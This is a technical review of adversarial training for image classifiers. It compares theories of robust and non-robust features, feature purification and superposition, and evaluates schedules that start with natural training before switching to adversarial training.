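Natural and adversarial training may change the weights differently because they teach a network to use different patterns in the same images. Alternatively, both may teach it mostly the same patterns, with adversarial training removing small impurities that an attacker can exploit. Adversarial training could keep most of the naturally trained weights if they are only slightly impure, but it would have to replace weights that respond to the wrong patterns.

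### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. They shift and scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled 1 and −1, a feature is $\rho$-useful for some positive $\rho$ if it agrees with the label on average:

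$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even when $\gamma=0$. It helps classify clean images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average.

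The weak features in the linear classifier discussed earlier are non-robust in this sense, and adversarial training tends to shrink their weights.

Ilyas and colleagues also describe a case where adversarial training reduces a feature's influence without eliminating it. The two classes are Gaussians with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance, and the best natural classifier gives each independent feature a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so they separate the classes equally well. Their natural weights are 1 and 10, so the classifier depends heavily on a feature that a change of 0.2 can move from one class's mean to the other's.

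In a slightly relaxed version of the adversarial problem, with a Euclidean budget, the learned mean stays the same but each variance $s$ becomes

$$\frac{s}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda}+\frac{s^2}{4}}$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. At $\lambda=10$, the two weights are 0.84 and 0.73. The robust classifier still uses both features but no longer depends mainly on the fragile one.

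### Two altered training sets

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain both kinds of feature by building altered training sets and training new networks on them naturally. To make a "robustified" set, they recorded how an adversarially trained network represented each training image in the layer just before the output. They then changed the pixels of an unrelated image by gradient descent until the network represented it in nearly the same way as the original, and gave the new image the original's label. Features that the robust network uses should therefore still predict the label, while other features should mostly reflect the unrelated starting image and so not predict the label.

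Natural training on images built from an adversarially trained network produced a new network with good clean accuracy and considerable robustness on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, although it was less accurate than the adversarially trained network. Training on images built from a naturally trained network produced good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture, so the images weren't just a coded copy of the old network's weights.

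This experiment shows that minimising the clean loss can produce a robust network if the training images contain mainly robust features. But an adversarially trained network had to identify those features first, so the experiment doesn't show that natural training can find them unaided.

The other altered set looks completely mislabelled. For each image, Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class, added a small perturbation that made a naturally trained network predict that class, and used the target as the new label. A frog might still look like a frog but have the label "truck". They picked the targets at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as labelling every frog "truck". The table gives accuracy on unmodified, correctly labelled test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

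| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Mislabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Mislabelled, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because the visible features predict the new label perfectly during training but are wrong at test time. A network that relied on them would classify every frog as a truck and score close to zero. The trained network reached 43.7%, which must come largely from the perturbations, since they contain information about the target class that people can't see. Its accuracy was 20 points lower than with random targets, which suggests that it also learned some of the misleading visible features.

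Clean images therefore contain predictive information that does not survive an attack, and natural training uses it even when robust features are available. This also helps explain why an attack on one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often after ordinary training.

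### Leaks, bugs and entangled features

A possible flaw in the random-target experiment is that the perturbations may leak a little robust information about the target class. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh, who found that this leakage alone gives a small amount of test accuracy. Leakage is a much less convincing explanation for the fixed-rule result, where the robust features as a whole favour the wrong class.

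Goh also pointed out a loophole in the definitions. Adding a useless fragile feature to a useful robust one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although its fragile part contains no information. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that their perturbations taught a new network to classify real images, which perturbing a useless part couldn't do. Their experiments therefore support a stronger claim than their definitions express.

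A stronger objection comes from Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues see the failure to transfer as support for their explanation of transfer, and they never claimed that non-robust features cause every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the remaining cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. Removing non-robust features from the training images wouldn't necessarily remove these bugs, so adversarial training may have to correct faults in the learned function as well as the choice of features.

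*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) calls for stronger evidence that non-robust features are useful. Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from networks trained with labels and tested them by training with labels again. If the features were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should also be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

The split between robust and non-robust features may be too sharp. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of robust ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker can alter a few whiskers more easily than a whole cat. If so, natural training learns meaningful patterns, though it relies too much on small pieces of them, and its features could still be a reasonable starting point for adversarial training.

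### Why natural training might choose fragile features

The altered datasets show that natural networks use non-robust features, but not why they rely on them when robust ones are present. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) proves one explanation for a two-layer convolutional network. In its artificial images, a few patches contain a strong, robust feature of the class, like a cat's ear, and many contain a weak, non-robust one, like a faint texture. The attacker's perturbations can be large enough to erase the weak feature but not the strong one.

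A network could fit the clean data almost perfectly using only the robust feature or only the non-robust one. Gradient descent mostly learns the non-robust feature because, although weaker, it appears in many more patches. Early in training, the growth of a feature's weight depends on the sum, over all patches, of the feature's strength cubed. In the paper's simulation, one patch contains a robust feature of strength 2 and fifteen patches contain a non-robust feature of strength 1. The sums are 8 and 15, so the weight on the non-robust feature tends to grow faster. By the time the network classifies the clean images correctly, the gradient has nearly vanished and the network has hardly learned the robust feature.

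Adversarial training begins in much the same way. While the weights are small, the one-step attack in the proof changes the images very little. As the network depends more on the non-robust feature, the attack cancels more of that feature, until the feature's weight stops growing. The robust feature keeps some of its strength under attack (0.8 in the simulation, where the attack budget is 1.2), and its weight keeps growing until it dominates. In the simulation, this switch came after about 150 epochs. Until then, the network had perfect clean accuracy and no robustness.

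Natural training could therefore replace the early phase of adversarial training with less compute, but in this model the network mostly learns a feature during that phase that it later has to stop relying on.

Li and Li also tracked feature learning on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Following Ilyas and colleagues, they reconstructed "non-robust" images from the representations of naturally trained networks and "robust" images from those of adversarially trained ones. They then tested other networks on these images throughout training. Natural training mainly improved accuracy on the non-robust images, whereas adversarial training limited that improvement and raised accuracy on the robust ones. The test is partly circular, because it scores naturally trained networks on images reconstructed from other naturally trained networks. It shows that the two regimes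 learn different features, but gives less information about how those features differ.

### Feature purification

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) offers a rival account in which natural training finds the right features but contaminates them slightly. Yuanzhi Li co-developed both theories.

Their account begins with a sparse-coding model of the data:

$$x=Mz+\xi$$

The columns of $M$ are $d$ perpendicular patterns, $z$ gives the amount of each pattern in the image, and $\xi$ is noise. Only about $k$ entries of $z$ are nonzero, where $k$ is smaller than $\sqrt d$. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of $z$, and the weights $w^\star$ give every pattern similar importance. The numerical example below uses 10,000 patterns, with 30 active in each image, and sets all unspecified constants to 1.

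The learner is a two-layer network of ReLU neurons. Each neuron outputs zero until its input exceeds a threshold, so the network can ignore small signals. This is essential to the argument because a linear classifier adds up every small signal, and a perturbation of Euclidean length around $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.01, can fool it. A network with a separate neuron for each pattern and suitable thresholds can resist perturbations whose length is a modest fraction of $1/\sqrt k$, which is about 0.18.

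Allen-Zhu and Li prove that natural training gets close to this solution but doesn't reach it. Up to scale, many of the neurons end up with weights of the form

$$w_i\approx M_j+\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\neq j}w^\star_{j'}M_{j'}$$

The neuron has learned one useful pattern, $M_j$, plus a tiny amount of nearly all the others, called a dense mixture. The mixture builds up because the sum of all the patterns, weighted by $w^\star$, agrees with the label on average, so each gradient step adds a little of it. Gradient descent responds to this local agreement even where the sum would make a poor classifier by itself.

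The mixture has little effect on clean images because only 30 patterns are active at once and their contributions largely cancel. In the example, it changes a neuron's input by about 0.003. But an attacker can spread a perturbation of length 0.1 over all 10,000 patterns and choose every sign so that the contributions add up. This changes the neuron's input by about 0.03, ten times as much. The mixtures in different neurons point in nearly the same direction, so one perturbation affects them all. That direction depends on the data rather than on the random starting weights, which would explain why attacks transfer between networks.

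Natural training does little to remove the mixture, because the mixture hardly affects the clean loss. Adversarial training removes it, because attacked images contain the dense perturbations that make the mixture increase the loss. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the naturally trained network has near-perfect clean accuracy and near-zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training with a one-step attack, starting from those weights, makes the network robust to almost any perturbation of a given size. The squared change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of their squared length.

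The proof depends on gradient descent, but *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result by comparing solutions directly. In its version of the sparse-coding model, many networks have a nearly minimal clean loss, including some whose neurons each combine several patterns, so the clean loss doesn't distinguish these networks from ones with single-pattern neurons, whichever algorithm minimises it. If the adversarial loss is also close to its minimum, almost every neuron responds to a single pattern.

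*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies data that form several clusters, each with its own feature. On such data, gradient descent tends to give each neuron an average of the cluster centres instead of one centre. An attacker can weaken the response to all of those features at once by moving the input in the direction opposite the average. The paper proves this for simplified data and finds similar behaviour on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also reports that more detailed supervision can improve robustness, which suggests that better labels could provide some of the robustness gained from adversarial training.

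### How close the weights stay

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for purification in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and in ResNet-34, using CIFAR-10. They compared each neuron's weights at random initialisation, after natural training and after further adversarial training, using the absolute value of the cosine between them. For most neurons, this value was roughly 0.8 or more between the natural and robust weights, and roughly 0.2 or less between either of these and the initial weights. It was also at most about 0.2 between different neurons in the same network, so the similarity between natural and robust weights wasn't simply due to all the neurons being alike.

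The ResNet-34 had over 80% clean accuracy and no robustness after natural training. After adversarial training, it had over 65% clean accuracy and over 42% robust accuracy against a Euclidean attack. So moderate changes to individual neurons accompanied a very large change in the network's behaviour.

However, the experimental procedure made a high cosine more likely. Allen-Zhu and Li first trained the whole ResNet adversarially, froze the layers below the one they wanted to study, and reset the rest. They then trained the reset layers naturally for 50 epochs and adversarially after that, so the natural and adversarial versions of the studied layer received the same robust inputs from the frozen layers. They stopped the final stage as soon as the network regained its earlier robustness, because with longer training, neurons can drift far from their starting weights or swap roles. The results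 show that a robust network exists fairly close to the natural one, but not that adversarial training normally stays that close.

A cosine of 0.8 also allows for more than a small correction. If the natural and robust weights have the same length, the difference between them is 63% as long as either one. If the robust neuron is the pure pattern and the natural neuron adds a perpendicular mixture to it, the mixture is three quarters as long as the pattern. In the numerical example above, the mixture is only 0.3 times as long, and the cosine is 0.96. Real networks may have much larger impurities than the theory describes, or adversarial training may change features as well as purify them.

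Allen-Zhu and Li rebuilt images from as few of a network's learned patterns as possible, and needed fewer patterns from robust networks than from natural ones. They then rebuilt adversarial perturbations from the robust patterns. Perturbations that fool a natural network required many patterns at once, more than those that fool a robust network. We would expect this if natural networks are vulnerable to dense perturbations and adversarial training removes that weakness.

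### Selection or purification

If the two regimes use different features, as the selection account holds, there is little reason to start adversarial training from natural weights. If the natural network depends mainly on fragile features, adversarial training has to build new ones, and further natural updates would strengthen the features the attacker exploits. If the purification account is right, the natural network has already learned most of what a robust network needs, and a short adversarial phase should be enough.

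According to Allen-Zhu and Li, natural training adds dense mixtures even to a network that starts with pure features. It should therefore be more useful before adversarial training than after it, and natural updates throughout training would partly undo adversarial training's purification of the features.

Neither theory alone can settle which features the two regimes learn, because each builds much of its conclusion into its assumptions about the data. Li and Li put robust and non-robust features in separate patches, so their network must favour one kind over the other. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, every pattern is robust, so there are no non-robust patterns for adversarial training to remove, only mixtures of robust ones.

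An experiment by Xing and colleagues rules out the simplest form of selection. They trained most of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, either naturally or adversarially, then froze those layers and trained a new last layer. They measured robust accuracy against PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Frozen layers | Last layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | 95.5% | 0.1% |
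| Natural | Adversarial | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| Adversarial | Natural | 84.7% | 42.9% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 83.6% | 48.4% |

An adversarially trained last layer on top of the natural network reached only 10.9% robust accuracy and lost half of the clean accuracy. If the network had computed good robust features alongside the fragile ones, this layer could have relied on them. The useful information must therefore be missing or mixed with fragile signals in a way that a linear layer can't undo. Purification predicts such mixing, but Li and Li's theory can also explain the result, since their natural network barely learns the robust features.

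The results from training on robustified images support the selection account. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, natural training produces a fragile network even when all the patterns in the data are robust, so filtering the images shouldn't improve robustness much, but Ilyas and colleagues found a considerable improvement. The theory's sparse-coding model may leave out non-robust features that real images contain, or training on filtered images may make the network less likely to learn dense mixtures, in a way the theory doesn't cover.

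The mislabelled images are less decisive evidence. Allen-Zhu and Li conjecture that this kind of training set works by putting dense mixtures directly into the images. A perturbation towards "truck" would then contain small amounts of many genuine truck patterns, and a new network could learn from these even if there were no separate class of non-robust features.

Some combination of the two accounts fits the evidence best. Naturally trained networks contain enough useful structure for adversarial training to find a robust solution nearby, but the data also contain fragile signals that natural training relies on and adversarial training suppresses. Neither account provides a clear measure of how much each process contributes in a real network.

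### Superposition

Recent work looks for the source of the mixing in how networks store features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together so that their effects add up. Dense mixtures create the same kind of weakness, although in Allen-Zhu and Li's model they form even when every pattern could have its own perpendicular direction.

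Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When the features were rarer in the data, the networks generally packed more of them into the hidden units and became more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Adversarial training reduced this packing. In one pair they examined closely, the naturally trained network had about twice as much interference between features as the adversarially trained one. Features that shared directions were arranged in very similar ways before and after adversarial training.

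The similar arrangements support purification, since adversarial training kept the overall structure and reduced the overlap. But a network that packs its features less tightly has room for fewer of them, so it may have to drop some. This would be a form of selection and could explain part of the loss in clean accuracy.

Nobody can directly count the features in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activity using a few features from a large learned set. For the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks with less error. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no alternative explanation. But activity that varies in fewer ways would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or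 not the features overlapped less.

In the network's last stage, clean images activated 126 autoencoder features on average and PGD examples activated 351, which is consistent with PGD combining many small effects. One-step adversarial examples activated only 128, so this pattern does not hold for all attacks.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested whether the overlap between features predicts what an attack looks like. In a synthetic task with more classes than dimensions, they used the overlaps to calculate the best perturbation. Its cosine similarity with the perturbation that PGD found was between 0.92 and 0.97. When the network had one dimension per class, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts, so superposition alone can create the vulnerability in this task.

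They then trained vision transformers, another type of image network, with a narrow layer before the output. For each attack, they used the overlap between the class directions to predict which other classes the perturbation would raise or lower. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, and 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded in the wider networks, so overlap in the last layer explains little of their vulnerability. Overlap in earlier layers might explain more.

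Even without a narrow layer, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 2 reduced the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in these networks from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Some ordinary training choices may therefore make natural networks more vulnerable to this kind of attack.

Stevinson and colleagues argue that whether a feature is robust or fragile depends on how the network stores it. The same pattern could be robust if it is stored separately from the directions that decide the class, and fragile if it overlaps with them. If so, adversarial training could make some natural features robust by changing how the network stores them. Their experiments did not include adversarial training, so the evidence that it reorganises features this way comes mainly, so far, from Gorton and Lewis's small networks.

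### Information about the input

Adversarial training also reduces the amount of information about the input that the network effectively uses. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, measure this with Fisher information, which is high when small changes to an image cause large changes in the network's representation $z$. For a Euclidean perturbation of length $\epsilon$, the largest change is approximately

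$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2=\epsilon}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z|x+\delta)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)\approx\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,s_{\max}$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the representation's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction. Limiting this change during training lowers $s_{\max}$ and so the Fisher information.

Random noise is a much weaker substitute for adversarial perturbations because it penalises the average sensitivity over all directions. If a CIFAR-10 network has a sensitivity of 100 in one direction and 0 in the other 3,071, an attack can exploit the full 100, while the average is about 0.03.

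One can adjust the pixels of a noise image until a robust network's representation of it matches that of a real photograph, and the result looks much like the photograph. The representation must therefore contain most of the photograph's details, which seems to conflict with the loss of information described above.

Terzi and colleagues resolve the conflict by distinguishing the information present from the information the classifier can use. They add noise to the weights, modelled on the randomness of gradient descent, and count only the information that survives. An exact reconstruction can rely on tiny differences in the representation that this noise would erase. By their approximation, adversarial training reduces the information that survives. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the weights also contained less Fisher information as the training budget grew.

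Lower effective information is compatible with both selection and purification, because a network becomes less sensitive whether it stops using fragile features or keeps the same features and removes the dense mixtures from them. Robust features can work well on new tasks that are very different from the original one, perhaps partly because the representation retains details that contribute little to the original classification.

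## Natural training first, adversarial training second

The simplest way to combine the two regimes is to train a network naturally and then switch to adversarial training on the same images. Only the weights carry over to the second phase. Robust fine-tuning also has two phases, but it starts from a backbone pretrained on other data and sometimes raises the perturbation budget gradually.

### Delayed Adversarial Training

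Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) call this schedule Delayed Adversarial Training in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, and proposed it to reduce training time. On their hardware, natural training of a WideResNet-28-10 for 155 epochs on CIFAR-10 took 2.2 hours, while adversarial training took 14.7 hours.

They suspected that much of the adversarial training in early epochs was wasted, because it defends weights that soon change. To check, they trained a WideResNet-28-10 adversarially from start to finish, then used its weights from earlier epochs to make adversarial versions of the test images. The finished network classified the examples from early epochs almost as well as clean images. The examples became much more harmful only around the first drop in the learning rate, after epoch 100, when the weights settled near their final values. A ResNet-50 showed the same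 pattern.

This test can't prove that early adversarial examples are useless for training, because a network that had learned a lot from them would also resist them at the end of training. Examples made for one network are also often weak against another. When Gupta and colleagues attacked a separate, naturally trained WideResNet-28-10, a network from delayed training still classified 86.7% of the resulting images correctly, compared with 87.9% of clean ones. A better test is to replace the early adversarial epochs with natural ones and see what is lost.

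Their program uses the natural training loss to determine when to switch. After each epoch, it compares the loss with the average over the previous $W$ epochs and starts adversarial training if the two differ by no more than $D$%. For example, if $W$ is 5, $D$ is 5 and the average is 0.20, the program switches when the loss is between 0.19 and 0.21. The researchers tuned $W$ and $D$ by experiment, which takes some extra computation.

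Each cell in the table gives the result for ordinary adversarial training first, then for delayed training. The attack is ten-step PGD with the usual budget of 8/255.

| Network and schedule | Hours | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, full | 14.7 / 7.8 | 86.8% / 87.9% | 48.5% / 49.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, stopped early | 10.9 / 4.1 | 87.1% / 87.9% | 49.2% / 53.6% |
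| ResNet-50, full | 6.8 / 3.7 | 75.2% / 74.4% | 41.0% / 41.1% |
| ResNet-50, stopped early | 5.0 / 1.8 | 73.2% / 72.2% | 42.3% / 41.6% |
| ResNet-18, full | 2.5 / 1.6 | 73.8% / 72.8% | 37.0% / 40.4% |

Gupta and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 2.5 times, and the early-stopped runs in the table slightly exceed that. When they roughly halved the number of epochs for the WideResNet, delaying adversarial training still cut training time by 28% and raised PGD accuracy by almost two points.

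The training times imply that the WideResNet switched to adversarial training at around epoch 86. Its early-stopped version had only about 30 adversarial epochs, compared with about 115 for the early-stopped baseline. That may explain its higher PGD accuracy, since a shorter adversarial phase leaves less time for robust overfitting. The delayed network also had a higher training loss and better test accuracy than the baseline, which also suggests less overfitting.

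But the baselines were weak. Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18 scored 51.81% under ten-step PGD with plain adversarial training, almost 15 points more than the baseline here, so the 3.4-point gain on that network is weak evidence for delayed training. The best delayed WideResNet scored 51.2% under hundred-step PGD, while Wang and colleagues got 50.96% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, with plain adversarial training of the same architecture. The gains from delayed training may mostly reflect a poor baseline recipe.

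### The learning rate at the switch

Gupta and colleagues also tried several fixed switching points. Switching before the learning rate dropped gave the WideResNet better results than ordinary adversarial training, but switching afterwards reduced both clean and robust accuracy. They attribute the reduction to the smaller steps, which keep the network from adapting to the adversarial examples, and conclude that adversarial training can't start from a fully converged natural network.

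The experiment does not establish that conclusion because it changed two things at once. With a late switch, adversarial training starts from a more converged network, but also at a much lower learning rate. Raising the rate again at the switch would separate the two explanations. The researchers reset it in their MNIST experiments but describe no reset for CIFAR-10.

Li, Li and colleagues (2023) report more detailed results in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 that fell to 0.01 after epoch 100 and 0.001 after epoch 150. For the adversarial phase they used temporal ensembling, a variant from Dong and colleagues that limits robust overfitting. The third column below sums the learning rates over all adversarial epochs, as a rough guide to how far the weights could still move.

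| Natural epochs | Training time | Summed learning rate | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18,000 s | 10.55 | 81.93% | 50.50% |
| 90 | 12,150 s | 1.55 | 81.20% | 49.44% |
| 100 | 11,500 s | 0.55 | 81.23% | 49.02% |
| 110 | 10,850 s | 0.45 | 81.67% | 49.11% |
| 140 | 8,900 s | 0.15 | 81.43% | 47.20% |
| 150 | 8,250 s | 0.05 | 77.27% | 43.60% |
| 160 | 7,600 s | 0.04 | 78.27% | 43.22% |

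Switching to adversarial training shortly after the first drop in the learning rate did little additional harm here. But moving the switch from epoch 140 to epoch 150 removed the last ten adversarial epochs at a rate of 0.01, and clean accuracy fell by 4.2 points and robust accuracy by 3.6. This fits the earlier WideResNet experiments, where the rate fell tenfold after epoch 100 and again after epoch 105, so almost any switch after the first drop left adversarial training with a rate of 0.001 or less.

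A low learning rate explains why robustness suffers, but it's less obvious why clean accuracy falls after more natural training. The first adversarial steps may disrupt the natural solution, and the remaining steps may be too small to build a good new one.

Li and colleagues recommend switching between epochs 110 and 140. They write that the method doesn't sacrifice robustness, but their AutoAttack results show that it does. Even switching at epoch 90 lowered robust accuracy by 1.1 points, and switching at epoch 140 lowered it by 3.3. Both drops are larger than the standard deviations they report for the delayed runs, which are between 0.08 and 0.57. Losing a point or so may be acceptable if it saves a third of the training time.

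### What the kernel shows

Li and colleagues chose this schedule after studying the neural tangent kernel, which measures how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. For a network with a single output $f_\theta(x)$, the kernel is

$$k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')$$

A small gradient step on $x'$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the output on $x$ by approximately

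$$-\eta\;k(x,x')\;\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_\theta(x')}$$

If the kernel value for two truck pictures is large and positive, a training step that raises the truck score of one also raises the score of the other. If the value is zero, the other's score stays about the same.

In a linear classifier, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input itself, so the kernel is $x\cdot x'$. For the inputs $(1,\,0.1)$ and $(1,\,-0.1)$, the kernel is 0.99, and training never changes it. In a deep network, the gradients depend on the weights, so the kernel changes as the network learns new features. Once the kernel stops changing, the network behaves like a linear model on a fixed set of features, which researchers call lazy training.

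Li and colleagues computed the kernel on 500 CIFAR-10 images after every epoch. On clean images, the kernel changed quickly for about ten epochs, stayed almost still until the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, and then changed again. Natural training and several kinds of adversarial training led to nearly the same kernel in the early phases and to very different ones after the drop. If the early kernel is the same either way, natural training produces it with less computation.

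Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, using ResNet-18s and a smaller budget of 4/255. They found that the kernel settles within about 30 epochs under either regime, but that adversarial training leads to a different kernel. They also trained a network naturally for 50 epochs and then adversarially for another 50. The kernel changed only a little at the switch compared with its rapid change at the start of training, so natural training had apparently brought it most of the way to its final adversarial form.

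In both studies, the natural kernel is fairly close to the adversarial one at that stage, so their results disagree less than they seem to. Kernel distance is also an uncertain guide to performance, because Li and colleagues found that networks initialised by different methods ended up with different kernels but similar accuracy. The loss under AutoAttack is therefore better evidence of what the natural phase fails to provide.

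### Freezing the kernel

Loo and colleagues tested how much of a network's robustness lies in its kernel. They trained a network naturally or adversarially for some number of epochs, froze its kernel, and trained a linear model on the frozen features using only clean images. They also subtracted the original network's output, so the earlier training could affect the result only through the features. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

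| Model | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 51.8% |
| Clean training on the kernel from 100 adversarial epochs | 55.5% |
| Clean training on the kernel from about 10 adversarial epochs | 62.1% |
| Ordinary natural training | About 0% |
| Clean training on the kernel from 100 natural epochs | 41.4% |

A few adversarial epochs followed by clean training on fixed features gave more robustness here than adversarial training throughout, although clean accuracy was somewhat lower. The delayed schedule uses the opposite order, with natural training first. The result for the natural kernel is more surprising, because the kernel came from a network with no robustness. That result is also imprecise, with a reported spread of almost ten points.

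In the experiment by Xing and colleagues, an adversarially trained last layer on a frozen, naturally trained network reached only 10.9% robust accuracy, at twice the budget. A linear model on the kernel uses one feature for every weight in the network, or about 11 million for a ResNet-18, while the last layer uses a few hundred. Natural training may therefore produce useful robust features that the last layer can't separate from the fragile ones.

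Loo and colleagues also report that adversarial training works well with a frozen natural kernel. Their best fixed-kernel result was 76.1% accuracy under PGD, 24 points above ordinary adversarial training at the same budget. A gap that large needs checking with AutoAttack.

Freezing a network's features doesn't by itself make them robust. Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, prove that wide networks trained in the lazy regime remain vulnerable to a one-step attack. Any robustness in a frozen kernel must come from what the network learned before the freeze. According to *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), robust features tend to be among the first that a network learns. This finding would favour a short natural phase, but it conflicts with Li and Li's theory, in which a naturally trained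 network learns mostly the fragile feature.

### Which layers have to change

If natural training supplies part of a robust network, some layers might not need retraining. Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024) tested this in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, using a ResNet-18, which has four blocks of layers followed by a linear classifier. They trained the network naturally on CIFAR-10, froze some blocks, reset the others to random weights, and trained only the reset blocks adversarially.

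Retraining the first block alone reduced both clean and robust accuracy. Retraining later blocks did less harm, and retraining the second and third together gave higher clean and robust accuracy than ordinary adversarial training of the whole network. Robustness in that version also stayed relatively stable late in training, whereas retraining the last two blocks led to robust overfitting. The pattern was similar when the unfrozen blocks started from their natural weights.

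A robust network can therefore keep a naturally trained first block, at least in this architecture. Adversarially training only the last layer failed, so the two results together suggest that the switch mainly has to change the middle of the network.

Their full method, Conserve-Update-Revise, selects individual weights instead of blocks. (Its acronym is CURE, but it has no connection with the certified training framework of that name.) It starts from a naturally trained network and gives each weight $w$ a score at every step:

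$$\alpha\left\|\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{clean}}}{\partial w}\right\|+(1-\alpha)\left\|\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{adv}}}{\partial w}\right\|$$

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the program leaves the lowest-scoring 30% of weights unchanged in that step. It also keeps a running average of the weights and penalises the network when its predictions differ from the averaged model's.

| Version | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
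|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 82.41% | 48.37% |
| Selective updates only | 81.27% | 49.06% |
| Averaged model only | 83.28% | 47.35% |
| Both | 86.76% | 49.69% |

Selective updating alone gained 0.7 points of robustness and lost 1.1 of clean accuracy, which looks like the usual trade-off. The large improvement appeared only with both parts. However, the first row of the ablation is identical to the result that Gowda and colleagues list for TRADES without a natural start, so some of the improvement attributed to the two parts may come from the natural weights. On a WideResNet-34-10, the full method's accuracy was 2.3 points higher than that of TRADES on clean data but 0.9 points lower under AutoAttack.

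### Saved computation

The best-supported benefit of a natural first phase is that it saves computation. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an adversarial epoch took 90 seconds and a natural one took 25, so making half of the epochs natural cut training time by 36%. Gupta and colleagues saved 47% on the WideResNet because they used a slightly larger share of natural epochs, and each of these took less computation relative to an adversarial epoch.

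Mixing natural and adversarial training within each batch can also save time. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) runs PGD only on the images estimated to be most influential and adds a clean loss over the whole batch. The time spent on attacks falls roughly in proportion to the number of images attacked, and there is no need to choose when to switch from natural to adversarial training. But the selection relies on margin estimates, which can be unreliable early in training.

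### Clean accuracy

Jiang and Singh compared adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with and without 50 epochs of natural training first. The network that started with natural training did better on clean images and under twenty-step PGD attacks. They suggest that natural training gives the network a better initial decision boundary, so it misclassifies fewer adversarial examples later.

However, the researchers ran the 50 epochs before the usual adversarial schedule without shortening it, so the network seems to have trained for longer. They describe no control of equal length. By their timings, the extra epochs take about as long as four adversarial ones, so the additional computation is small. But the extra epochs add nearly 20,000 weight updates, while four adversarial epochs would add about 1,600. A fair comparison would give plain adversarial training the same number of updates and use each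 network's best checkpoint on a validation set, to limit the effect of robust overfitting.

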